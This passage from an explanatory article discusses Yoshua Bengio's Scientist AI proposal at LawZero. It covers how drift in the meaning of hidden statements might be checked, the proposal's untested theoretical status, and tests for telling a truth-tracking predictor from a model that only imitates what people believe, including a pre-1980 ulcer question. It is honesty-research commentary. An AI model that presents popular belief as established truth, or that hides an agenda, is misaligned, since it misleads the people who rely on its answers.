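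In the same talk, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meanings of the hidden statements would drift, and he suggested checking them against what an ordinary language model would say. This check would detect a hidden statement that had come to mean something strange, but not one that had come to mean "people believe this", because the ordinary model learned from what people believe.

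So far, Scientist AI is mostly a theory. Bengio and colleagues list what the program that converts documents must do but don't provide a finished one, and they report no experiments. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero planned to train a rough early version within a year. He also said his guarantees require training a model from scratch, although the group might first adjust an existing model to see whether it becomes more honest. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the work a formal case that rests on assumptions and says the researchers propose experiments to test them.

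Bengio and colleagues suggest tests such as rephrasing a question, translating it, asking about its opposite, and comparing "X is true" with "someone said X". A model that had learned only what informed people believe could pass all of these, since those beliefs are fairly consistent too. A more revealing test would be to train a model only on text from before 1980 and ask it what causes ulcers. An ordinary imitator should answer stress and acid. If Scientist AI works as Bengio hopes, it should at least assign that answer a lower probability and give some weight to the bacteria that pathologists had already seen.
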